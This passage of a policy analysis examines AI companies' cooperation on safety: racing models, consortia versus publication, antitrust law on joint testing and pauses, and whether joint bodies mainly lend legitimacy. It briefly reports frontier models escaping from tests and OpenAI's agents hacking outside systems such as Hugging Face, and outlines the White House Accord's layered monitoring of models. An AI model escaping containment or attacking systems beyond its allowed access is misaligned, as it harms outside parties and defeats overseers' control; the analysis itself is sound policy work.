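These percentages aren't forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set how much arriving early improves a company's chance of winning the prize to make the companies race at the assumed speed. The model also leaves out what companies earn from customers during the race. The model is more useful for comparing policies. Pooling research helps in this model but leaves the companies' reason for racing in place. A 25% improvement in safety research lowers the risk by 9 percentage points after the companies adjust, while a common limit on capability research, set at the level that is best for the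 three companies together, lowers it by 69 points, to 6%.

Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that some safety research could even encourage restraint. In it, AI causes no danger as long as capabilities stay below a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research advances. When the threshold rises faster, companies that stay below it can also move faster, so they give up less by holding back, and restraint is easier to sustain. But if the danger of going above the threshold falls, racing becomes more attractive. Research that shows how to build more capable models safely is therefore better for restraint than research that makes a reckless release less likely to end badly. Even very fast safety progress doesn't rule out a race, because each company may still race if it expects the other to.

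All these models assume that companies respond sensibly to risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people actually behave. In the experiment, 338 participants raced in pairs over at least five rounds. In each round, a participant could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they raised the participant's own chance of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

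In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, people chose unsafe moves about as often when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%. They were more likely to choose them after their opponent had done so and when they were falling behind. If companies behave like this, a small drop in risk may not make them speed up, but a rival's reckless release will. A joint body could then do more good by reassuring its members that the others are being careful than by lowering the risk itself. However, the researchers had not planned to test the effects of opponents and race position, and their participants risked only their own winnings, while an executive also has to think about investors, employees and the public.

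### Does a consortium add anything to open publication?

Companies could also share safety research by simply publishing it. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, publishing everything would raise the spillover to 1 while each company still decided alone how much research to do. With the same numbers as before, and a spillover of 0.2 at the start, the results are:

| Arrangement | Research per company | Total cut in each company's costs |
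|---|---|---|
| Mostly secret, choosing alone (β = 0.2) | 2.63 | 3.16 |
| Published in full, choosing alone (β = 1) | 1.43 | 2.86 |
| Shared in full, choosing together (β = 1) | 4.00 | 8.00 |

When two companies publish their research, each can use the other's results, but both do so much less research that their costs fall slightly less than they would without publishing. Costs fall much further if the companies also agree on how much research to do. The main benefit of a consortium is therefore that its members commit to paying for research, more than that they share the results.

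Companies in a consortium may also share research more thoroughly than they could through journal articles. In an erratum to the same paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) noted that members of a research agreement learn more from one another than outsiders do, and that the spillover could reach 1 with perfect communication, such as in a shared laboratory. They also expected more spillover from general, pre-competitive research than from work on specific products. SEMATECH's staff loans likewise conveyed more than written reports.

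Publishing has the large advantage of making research available to everyone, including Chinese companies, open-weight developers and American companies that never joined, any of which could be the weakest link. The model also leaves out a reason to publish. A company that releases good safety research gets credit for it and attracts researchers, so it may keep doing the work even though rivals can copy it.

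A joint body can combine these advantages by funding research collectively and publishing most of the results. The Forum's AI Safety Fund already works roughly like this, and the Virology Capabilities Test shows that the results can be useful well beyond the companies that paid for them. The companies then need a private channel only for information that would help attackers, such as working jailbreaks, and for warnings about unreleased models. The drawback is free riding, which matters less when a few large companies each gain more from the research than their share of the cost.

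Gan found that open source could slow a race to the pace companies would choose together. But this finding applies when companies publish their capabilities discoveries immediately and in full, so that nobody can get ahead. Publishing safety research does not change the reward for arriving first.

### The race to the top

Dario Amodei's "race to the top" is an argument that good practices can spread without a consortium. Two of its main mechanisms are recruitment and published techniques. Amodei also expects customers and the media to put some pressure on companies that lag behind, and thinks detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the whole industry. He distinguishes the strategy from trying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

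Amodei admits that the strategy involves a tension, because a company has more influence on its rivals when it leads, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Anthropic could therefore persuade others to adopt a better safeguard while giving them a reason to move faster. He argues that Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, and that the company has at times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But the record doesn't show how fast the field would have moved if Anthropic had never existed.

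The most visible evidence for a race to the top is the spread of safety frameworks. By November 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced one, over half of them that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The practice did not spread very fast, though. *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic. The post accepts that competition can create pressure for safety, especially when customers complain about unreliable models, but argues that this pressure won't get every relevant developer to adopt safe enough practices.

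Governments probably deserve much of the credit for the frameworks too. Most of the companies published theirs after an international summit in Seoul in 2024, and European and Californian rules have since started to rely on these documents. It's hard to tell whether a company published its framework to copy Anthropic, keep a promise to governments or prepare for a law.

The companies copied the idea of a safety framework much more readily than they copied the best parts of one another's frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice in any of the 12 frameworks for each criterion would have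 scored 54%.

The gap was widest in governance, which covers matters such as who makes safety decisions and who checks them. The best existing practices would have earned 75%, while the median was 20%. That is discouraging, because appointing a senior risk officer requires no scientific breakthrough, and a company could copy the practice from a rival's public document within months. Good risk analysis for AI is much harder, since some of the methods don't exist yet.

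Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so a model might count as acceptable because rivals' models were already as dangerous. If many companies used that standard, one careless release could lower it for all of them. The scores measure companies' written commitments, though, and some companies may be more careful in practice than their documents require.

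There is less evidence about the spread of technical methods. RLHF became common across the industry, but companies had commercial reasons to adopt it. The many downloads of Anthropic's free dataset of attacks show interest, but not that any models became safer. And FAR.AI's jailbreak tests found a wide gap between frontier models in 2026, which would be surprising if the methods behind the strongest safeguards spread easily.

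The race to the top therefore seems to work best for practices that are cheap, easy to see or good for business. Amodei's example depends on job candidates knowing and caring about a practice. Few candidates or customers would notice a slightly better monitor for AI agents inside a company, even though it might prevent a serious accident. A joint body can fund such work directly, but its members still have to install the monitor and leave it on when it slows them down.

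## Does competition law allow rivals to cooperate on safety?

US competition law lets AI companies do most kinds of safety research together, but it probably doesn't let them agree among themselves to slow down. A shared rule on when a model is safe enough to release falls in between. The question became urgent in September 2026, when the heads of several frontier companies publicly backed a slower pace and customers sued the companies within a week.

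### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Taken literally, this would outlaw many ordinary contracts, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints.

Some agreements between competitors are illegal "per se", meaning that a court condemns them without considering whether they did any good. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output, because they hardly ever help customers. Having a good cause is not a defence. Felstead warns that if two AI companies set a minimum price for their safest models to fund more safety research, a court could treat it as ordinary price fixing.

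Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but not every benefit counts. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points to a 1978 case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public.

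Companies can probably still cite safety as a justification when their joint work gives customers a better product. For example, two companies that develop a better test for dangerous behaviour can say that it improved their models. If they instead agree to stop racing, they have to argue that the competition itself is dangerous, which is very close to the argument the engineers lost.

Section 1 applies only if there is an agreement. A company that pauses on its own doesn't violate it, and neither does a rival that independently decides to follow. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all enforce the law. A private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the actual loss.

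### Four kinds of cooperation

The table places four kinds of safety cooperation in order of legal risk.

| Cooperation | Likely test | Risk | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning a rival about a vulnerability | Rule of reason | Low | Adding release dates, prices or customer data |
| Testing models together | Rule of reason | Low to medium | Seeing a rival's unreleased models |
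| A common standard for releasing models | Probably rule of reason | Medium | Making the standard binding, or shaping it to keep rivals out |
| An agreed pause | Possibly illegal per se | High | Penalties for any company that carries on |

Companies can warn each other about vulnerabilities with little risk under competition law, because the warnings reveal almost nothing about future products or prices. Joint testing is nearly as safe if the models are already on sale, as they were when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's in 2025. If the models are unreleased, a company could work out what its rival is about to sell and adjust its own plans. Using an outside tester such as METR largely avoids this problem.

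The legal risk of a release standard depends on what the companies promise. A shared scale for grading danger leaves each company free to decide what to do about a bad grade. But if they all promise not to release any model above a certain grade, the promise works much like an output restriction for a model that fails. They could reduce the risk by using objective tests, having an independent party run them, and letting a company release its model as soon as it passes. The standard should also be a minimum that any company can exceed, since the European carmakers' AdBlue agreement was illegal largely because it discouraged them from doing better than the law required.

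### Why a pause can count as an output restriction

An output restriction is an agreement among competitors to make or release less than they otherwise would. During a pause, AI companies would stop developing or releasing certain models, so customers would get fewer models, or get them later. The Supreme Court said in *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about televised college football, that courts ordinarily condemn such agreements per se.

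In that case, however, the Court used the rule of reason because sports teams can't play one another unless they agree on some rules. AI companies would find it hard to make the same argument, since they have sold competing models for years without a joint pause. Judges are sometimes reluctant to apply the per se rule to unfamiliar arrangements, so a better argument might be that courts have no experience of pauses meant to prevent a catastrophe.

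The risk also depends on the design. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then stop work on similar models until someone has investigated the danger and put precautions in place. Felstead assessed four versions of it:

- Voluntary pausing: each company decides for itself, under public pressure. The legal risk is small because the companies haven't agreed to anything, but for the same reason any of them can carry on.
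- A pausing agreement: the companies sign a contract to have their models tested, tell one another about failures and stop work when a model fails. A court could well treat this as illegal per se.
- A mutual auditor: each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause if one company's model fails. This is easier to defend if the tests leave the auditor no discretion, but one company's failure still stops another company's work.
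- A legal requirement: the government orders the pause. Companies that obey the order do not violate antitrust law.

Companies can't easily make a pause both effective and legally safe. To trust a pause, each company would want its rivals to make a firm commitment, report failures, allow checks and face consequences for cheating. Felstead notes that these same features would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

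OpenAI's charter, an early example of the problem, promises that if a careful rival gets close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) distinguishes between the two halves of this promise. OpenAI could stop competing without anyone's consent, but the rival would presumably have to accept its help, and the two companies would then have an agreement under which one of them leaves the market. The charter is so vague about what would trigger the promise that the case may never arise.

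### The research act

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act is the best existing protection for joint safety research. It grew out of the 1984 law that cleared the way for SEMATECH. It guarantees that courts will judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason, though it does not exempt anyone from antitrust law. If the venture has notified the Justice Department and the FTC, its members can also limit any damages to the actual loss, which in the earlier example would be $100 million instead of $300 million. They may recover their legal fees if they win.

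A qualifying venture can run experiments, build and test prototypes, and exchange research information. Designing tests together and agreeing on how to measure a model's resistance to attack would probably both qualify. But the act excludes agreements that restrict what a member sells, so it would not protect a pause and might not protect a binding release standard. Members can exchange information about costs, prices or marketing only if the research reasonably requires it. The act also refers to people "making or performing a contract", so it is less certain to protect an informal call between two companies' safety teams.

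Standards bodies get similar protection under a 2004 amendment, but only if their procedures are open, balance different interests and allow appeals. The amendment covers the body but not the companies that take part in it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore remain exposed even if their planned Standards Authority qualified, and it might not qualify if the three companies controlled it.

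### The cybersecurity law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further than the research act because it creates an exemption from antitrust law. Under it, companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange information about a cyber threat, or help one another deal with it, for cybersecurity purposes.

The exemption applies to threats to information systems. It would clearly cover a warning that someone is trying to break into a company's servers and steal a model. It is less clear whether it covers a jailbreak that makes a model write hacking tools, and it seems not to cover a model's ability to help with a biological weapon. Felstead sees some merit in the view that the law already covers some AI safety research, but he would prefer Congress to say so explicitly.

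The law also lapsed on 30 September 2026, unless Congress has extended it again. In February 2026 Congress extended it only to that date, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A draft House bill on AI would have kept it going through fiscal 2035, but a long renewal had stalled, partly because of political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency, ArcaMax reported.

### Official guidance

In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on how they judged cooperation between competitors. The agencies promised to apply the rule of reason to a restriction that was reasonably necessary to a genuine joint project, even if it would otherwise be illegal per se. Companies that share a laboratory, for example, may need to restrict how each uses the others' secrets, but they don't need to delay their products to run the laboratory.

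The guidelines also had "safety zones", in which the agencies presumed that cooperation was lawful. One covered companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. The leading AI companies would probably have fallen outside both zones if they had all worked together.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they relied on outdated policy and did not reflect how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, dissented. By June 2026 the agencies had opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance, and several respondents asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety. In November antitrust experts were still asking for guidance on the subject.

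Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which it says how it would respond to a specific plan. This suits a shared test laboratory, since the companies can describe exactly what they want to do. But a favourable letter states only the department's intentions. It doesn't stop a customer or a state attorney general from suing, and a later administration may have other priorities. The experts also wanted the agencies to answer faster, a point one of them stressed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

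The EU exempts many joint research agreements from its competition rules, on the grounds that companies with complementary skills can together produce better or cheaper products. However, competitors generally qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25%, and the exemption doesn't cover agreements to limit output. The largest AI companies would probably have to defend joint research on its merits even if the US gave them an exemption, because they also sell in Europe.

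### What Amodei and OpenAI disagreed about

In his September essay, Amodei called for common safety standards and limits on the rate of AI progress, and said that some of the most useful coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. He asked the government to mediate the companies' discussions "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

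The Justice Department or the FTC could grant a waiver promising not to sue the companies, but customers and states could still sue. The companies would need protection in a statute to prevent those lawsuits.

Sam Altman said that OpenAI could start work without an exemption or new legislation. Chris Lehane, its policy chief, did not expect to need a waiver either, and cited the airlines as a precedent. Some experts in Yildirim (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, similarly pointed to Obama administration guidance under which companies could share information to defend themselves against cyberattacks.

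OpenAI and Anthropic may disagree less than it seems. Rivals can share safety information without agreeing to limit output, as airlines do when they share information about crashes and near misses. If OpenAI was thinking mainly of tests and standards, it was probably right that existing law is sufficient. Amodei also wanted limits on the pace of progress, and he was right to expect those to cause legal trouble.

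On 18 September four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, and that they had done so largely on 12 September, the day Amodei's essay appeared and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported it. The subscribers argued that a slower pace would make their subscriptions less valuable. They said they did not object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

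The subscribers will have to prove that there was an agreement. Executives' praise for the same essay does not clearly show one, and the essay described coordinated limits as still needing the government's help. But OpenAI has said that it worked with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks that summer, and the plaintiffs will want to know what they discussed. Even a weak case can be expensive to defend, so corporate lawyers have a reason to be careful about future talks between the companies.

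### The Schiff–Banks bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill on the subject, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, on 23 July 2026, with two sponsors from the House. Banks presented it mainly as a defence against China, and his office's *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) emphasises espionage and the copying of American models.

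The bill would also let companies coordinate limited delays or restrictions to address defined AI security risks, according to PRIA's summary, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. The companies would have to give written notice to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division and accept limits on how they used the information. A court could stop them if their conduct harmed competition or made the security risks worse.

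The wording of the proposed antitrust exemption seems to have become more cautious over time. In 2025 the Law Reform Institute was drafting an exemption called the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act. In June 2026 Representative Bob Latta, later a sponsor of the July bill, offered a House amendment with nearly the same title. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* said that sharing information in good faith about AI security risks would not violate antitrust law, and it also covered coordinated delays. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) instead describes the July bill as creating a "targeted affirmative defense". With an affirmative defence, customers can still sue, and the company has to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address a covered risk.

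That is a reasonable compromise, because a company with good records of a real safety problem could win, while a company using safety as a pretext would have to explain itself in court. But it would do less to reassure a company that mainly fears being sued.

The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had tried to attach an exemption to the defense bill. By then an antitrust exemption had powerful opponents, including Senator Josh Hawley, who said there was "no world" in which he would agree to let some of the most powerful companies in history collaborate in this way. Senate Majority Leader John Thune expected that passing anything on AI in the near term would be difficult.

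### The case against an exemption

FTC chairman Ferguson objected that the companies wanted both new regulations, which he argued would make it harder for others to enter the market, and an antitrust exemption, which would let the companies already in it work together. He said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of the combination (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion, and Attorney General Todd Blanche declined to prejudge the matter. By October, however, the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

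Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who had accused the leading labs of forming a cartel, made much the same argument from a competitor's point of view. He wrote in his essay that "oligopolies" were using fear to bend competition rules and "dictate the terms for everyone else". Gomez has an interest in the matter, since Cohere would have to meet standards written by larger rivals. Cohere's safety framework also scored lowest of the 12 that Stelling and colleagues compared, but he could still be right about who would benefit from an exemption.

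On the left, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse". They instead proposed a way to structure the companies' safety talks until "real leadership" arrives in Washington. Without an exemption, enforcers and customers can still sue if the companies start to discuss prices or release dates. But the companies may then avoid discussing pace altogether, even if it is the most important subject.

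Most of the antitrust experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also rejected a formal exemption. Several thought guidance from the agencies would be enough. One said industries had long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another objected to weighing lost competition against safety, because agencies have no expertise in doing so and National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States may forbid it. A third thought the companies' behaviour had shown that their incentives were wrong, and wanted the government to regulate the danger directly.

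Felstead doesn't want a general exemption either. He has proposed that Congress amend the research act to allow temporary pauses tied to specific dangers, such as a newly discovered capability, through a transparent, reviewable process. He also suggested new guidelines, wider use of business reviews, and an information-sharing exemption modeled on the 2015 cybersecurity law. He thought the cleanest solution would be a law requiring companies to stop at certain danger thresholds, because they then wouldn't need to agree with each other to stop, but he considered it the least likely in the near term.

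### Is the law a real obstacle to sharing research?

The Office of Senator Schiff, which supports the bill, argues that legal uncertainty discourages companies from working together on threat assessments, tests and safeguards. An article in Just Security adds that adversaries are helped to catch up when companies cannot act together against copying. Anthropic told a US agency in 2024 that clearer rules would help determine "whether and how" companies could cooperate on safety standards.

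Competition law appears to be a fairly small obstacle to joint safety research. The Forum's members took about a year to work out the scope and legal protections of their agreement, but they signed it without an antitrust exemption. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. They and Google were already sharing information about copying in April 2026, three months before the senators introduced a bill to help companies share such information. Felstead himself thinks most joint testing and sharing of incident reports would probably survive a lawsuit. Miller, who advises companies on antitrust law, argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver implies.

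It is harder to know what the companies would have done with better legal protection. Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested only released models because they feared regulators. They may equally have wanted to keep their next products secret. The two motives are hard to separate because the most legally sensitive information, such as what an unreleased model can do, is also what a company least wants a rival to know. A company can cite antitrust law as its reason for refusing to share such information when its real reason is commercial.

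New guidance would therefore protect companies and also serve as a useful experiment. If the agencies said clearly that companies may test one another's unreleased models under certain conditions, and the companies still didn't, the law was probably never the main problem. Guidance is also less risky than an exemption because the agencies can withdraw it if companies abuse it.

Competition law is a real obstacle to agreements on pace, since the companies would be promising to release less, however carefully the agreement is drafted. The obstacle matters because a common limit on capability research lowered the risk far more than better safety research did in Gan's model. But courts have good reasons to distrust such promises, and a company that is already ahead could gain from a rule that keeps everyone in their current place. A pause ordered by the government would avoid the legal problem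 and also bind companies that refuse to join.

### Who would be shut out?

If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the standards for everybody, the most exposed companies would be smaller developers and those that publish open-weight models.

Cost would be the main problem for smaller developers. Suppose a standard requires $10 million of testing for each new model. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it on one model, while a company with $100 million would spend 10%. The leaders already do such tests, so they could overlook this burden without intending any harm. A threshold that exempts less capable models, as Hassabis proposed, would remove most of the problem until a small company got close to the frontier.

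Open-weight developers might be unable to meet a safety standard, however much they spent. They would fail one that required them to monitor their users or recall copies of a model. They would have a better chance with a standard that limited how much help a model may give to someone making a weapon, because they could try to meet it through training.

Some of this exclusion would be justified. If anyone can strip the safeguards from a highly capable open-weight model, a strict standard should make that model harder to release, even though competitors would benefit. But a rule written to protect the leading companies may have the same wording as one written to protect the public. Outsiders can check whether the requirement matches a measured danger and whether the leading companies' own models must also meet it.

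Companies have misused safety standards to block competitors. Around 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit, the pipes that protect wiring in buildings, faced competition from plastic. An association that wrote a widely used electrical code was about to approve plastic conduit. The steel companies recruited new members to attend its annual meeting and vote against the proposal, which narrowly failed. A plastic manufacturer sued, and in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court held that the leading steel company was not immune from antitrust law. There were real questions about whether burning plastic conduit gave off toxic fumes, but the steel companies had relied on recruited votes instead of the evidence.

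The plastic manufacturer could at least take part in that association and see how it reached its decision. Neither Cohere nor the main open-weight developers have a reported role in the working group behind the Standards Authority. The three founders could give such companies a say in drafting the requirements, publish the evidence for each one, and let an independent panel hear appeals. These steps would also bring the Authority closer to the open procedures that the research act requires of a standards body. An exemption would give the founders less reason to take them, because an excluded competitor would find it harder to sue.

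## Do joint safety bodies mainly lend the companies legitimacy?

Joint safety bodies cost their members very little, and no member is publicly known to have held back a model because of one. Both facts are consistent with the charge that these bodies mainly give companies legitimacy without changing what the companies do. The charge is harder to support with political evidence. Voluntary pledges have helped the White House defend its preference for self-regulation, but three states have passed AI safety laws anyway, and some of the companies have asked for stricter laws.

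### The charge

The critics' case doesn't depend on anyone lying. Karpf accepts that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which can revise them as soon as they get in its way. In a newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf added that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned, so the public can't rely on the industry to restrain itself.

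Karpf's argument about self-regulation in general also applies to joint bodies. An accident makes people want rules. The companies announce a forum, a standards authority or an accord, and busy lawmakers can then tell voters that somebody is dealing with the problem. The companies continue to race, having paid a small sum and made no enforceable promises.

Karpf also described how an outside check can weaken without anyone corrupting it. He kept seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who has the same skills, sits in the same office and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for one of those jobs. If the company's funders pay the evaluator a matching salary, the evaluator depends on them instead. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who thought METR was too small and too dependent to be a meaningful check on Anthropic. A standards authority that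 three companies paid for would have similar trouble with its staff.

Some critics of self-regulation know the technology industry well. In September 2026 Bill Gates said it was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it, Stan reported.

A body's effect can differ from its members' intentions. Engineers at six companies may share jailbreaks purely to protect the public, yet a senator may cite their work as a reason not to regulate the companies. Equally, a company that joins only for publicity may fix a flaw because a rival warned it. The tobacco companies set out to deceive people with their research council, while the chemical industry's code may have given its members cover without any such plan. So the most important evidence is what joint bodies do: when they appear, what they cost, whether they bind anyone and how people use them in politics.

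### Do they appear when regulation threatens?

The Frontier Model Forum's founders announced it in 2023 just before an expected round of lawmaking. The companies' joint commitments in 2026 also followed closely on public pressure:

- July: the companies disclose that their models have escaped from tests. The same month brings nationwide protests against data centres, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, and 1,386 employees of frontier companies call for tools to control the pace of AI in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).
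- 3 August: Senate Democrats publish a letter amid pressure from both parties for a public framework, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #79* reports.
- 4 August: leading AI companies meet at the White House, which leads to a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. The government keeps its rulebook private, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.
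- 15 September: OpenAI confirms the plan for a joint standards body.
- 22 September: 21 countries and the EU call for international oversight of frontier AI.
- 29 September: six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- Early December: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are among those signing the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments on responsible development that a British foundation drafted, according to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

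Critics would predict this order of events. But the July incidents alarmed the companies as well as the lawmakers, and companies acting out of fear would also have started to cooperate at about this time.

Joint work is more informative about the companies' motives when they face less political pressure. The Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025. That year, politicians in Washington tried to stop states from regulating AI without passing federal rules in their place. If the members had wanted only protection from Congress, they would have had little reason to spend a year negotiating the agreement. They still faced some pressure, though, because California was working on its own law.

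The founders of the Standards Authority first wanted federal oversight, which also counts against the simplest version of the charge, since companies trying to avoid a regulator would be unlikely to want it. But they went ahead without it, so the Authority could sound like a regulator without having a regulator's powers.

### How small is the spending?

The table compares the funding for joint safety work with the money two of the companies were raising in late 2026. The last two figures come from Basu and from ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

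| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, revenue in fiscal 2025 | $3 million |
| AI Safety Fund, total since 2023 | $12 million |
| UK's Alignment Project, total including government money | £27 million (roughly $36 million) |
| OpenAI, private funding sought in September 2026 | at least $30 billion |
| Anthropic, proceeds of its November 2026 share sale | $81 billion |

Money raised isn't the same as spending on computing power, but the gap would be large even if Anthropic spent only a tenth of its proceeds on computing power. That tenth would be $8.1 billion, or about 160 times the first three rows combined, even though those rows include several years of contributions and a lot of money from governments and philanthropists. It would pay for the Forum at its 2025 size for 2,700 years.

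Computing power is a harsh standard for joint safety work, because passing on a warning takes very little of it. A comparison with the companies' own safety work is fairer. Along with delaying training, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models' capabilities to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. At the entry-level salary that Karpf mentioned, 100 people would cost $40 million a year in salaries alone, about 13 times the Forum's annual revenue.

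This comparison shows that at least one frontier company is spending substantial money on safety, which counts in the companies' favor. But it also counts against the joint bodies, because the companies would probably put more than a tiny part of their safety budgets into joint work if they thought it was among the best ways to reduce risk.

### Has a joint body made anyone hold back?

The Forum has not announced a penalty against any member, and its voluntary rules leave members with few duties that they could violate.

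A warning may have delayed a release without outsiders hearing about it. Companies like to publicise their restraint, as Anthropic did in November, so a long series of secret delays is unlikely. But since September, when customers sued four companies for allegedly agreeing to slow down, companies have had a good legal reason not to disclose that a conversation with a rival led them to delay a model.

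The White House Accord is more demanding than the Forum's rules. Mascellino describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during both training and deployment. It also makes sure that they don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
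3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The first layer covers the period before release, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and when Hassabis's proposed body would have had no role. The fourth layer could be just as useful, because a board committee that hears directly from the safety team would make internal warnings harder to ignore. On the day of the signing, The New York Times revealed that OpenAI's executives had dismissed such warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

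However, the accord created no new legal requirements, and President Trump called it only "morally binding". It also does not limit how capable models may become or how quickly, so a company could satisfy all four layers while developing models as fast as before.

The White House, not the Forum, arranged the accord. Two of the six signatories, Nvidia and xAI, aren't Forum members. Amazon and Microsoft are members but didn't sign. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so the accord may eventually produce another joint body.

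### Who uses the pledges in politics?

So far, politicians have made the clearest use of the companies' voluntary promises. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president presented the accord as a result of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", and his adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Basu concluded that the accord made self-regulation Washington's formal response to the year's safety failures.

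That is close to what critics would expect if joint safety bodies mainly lend the companies legitimacy. But Trump had resisted new safety rules before the accord, so the accord may only have given him a better argument for a decision he had already made. The added legitimacy would matter most if it had changed someone's mind, and nobody has shown that it did.

The executives who signed the pledge used it in different ways. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". In a November essay calling for binding law, he cited it as support for putting outside evaluators in every frontier company. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said at the White House that safety was how companies earn trust. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the need for public confidence in the technology, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Both men had reportedly opposed the earlier plan for a standards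 body under federal oversight. Critics worry most when executives oppose a regulator and then sign a voluntary pledge in the name of public trust.

The evidence against the Forum is much weaker. The Forum says it doesn't lobby, and there is no prominent case of a company citing its membership as a reason to reject a bill. If the Forum, founded in 2023, was meant to reassure lawmakers, it didn't work very well in the states. California passed a frontier AI law in 2025, and New York and Illinois followed with similar ones.

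### Did the race slow down in late 2026?

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining, the first stage of training its next model, in January instead of November. The company wanted the time to improve its models' alignment and the security of their weights, and said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

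Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors, and the wait delays the newest system from joining that work. Amodei proposed that the law require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group, estimated how much difference these measures would make. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported these median delays:

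| Measure | What arrives later | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
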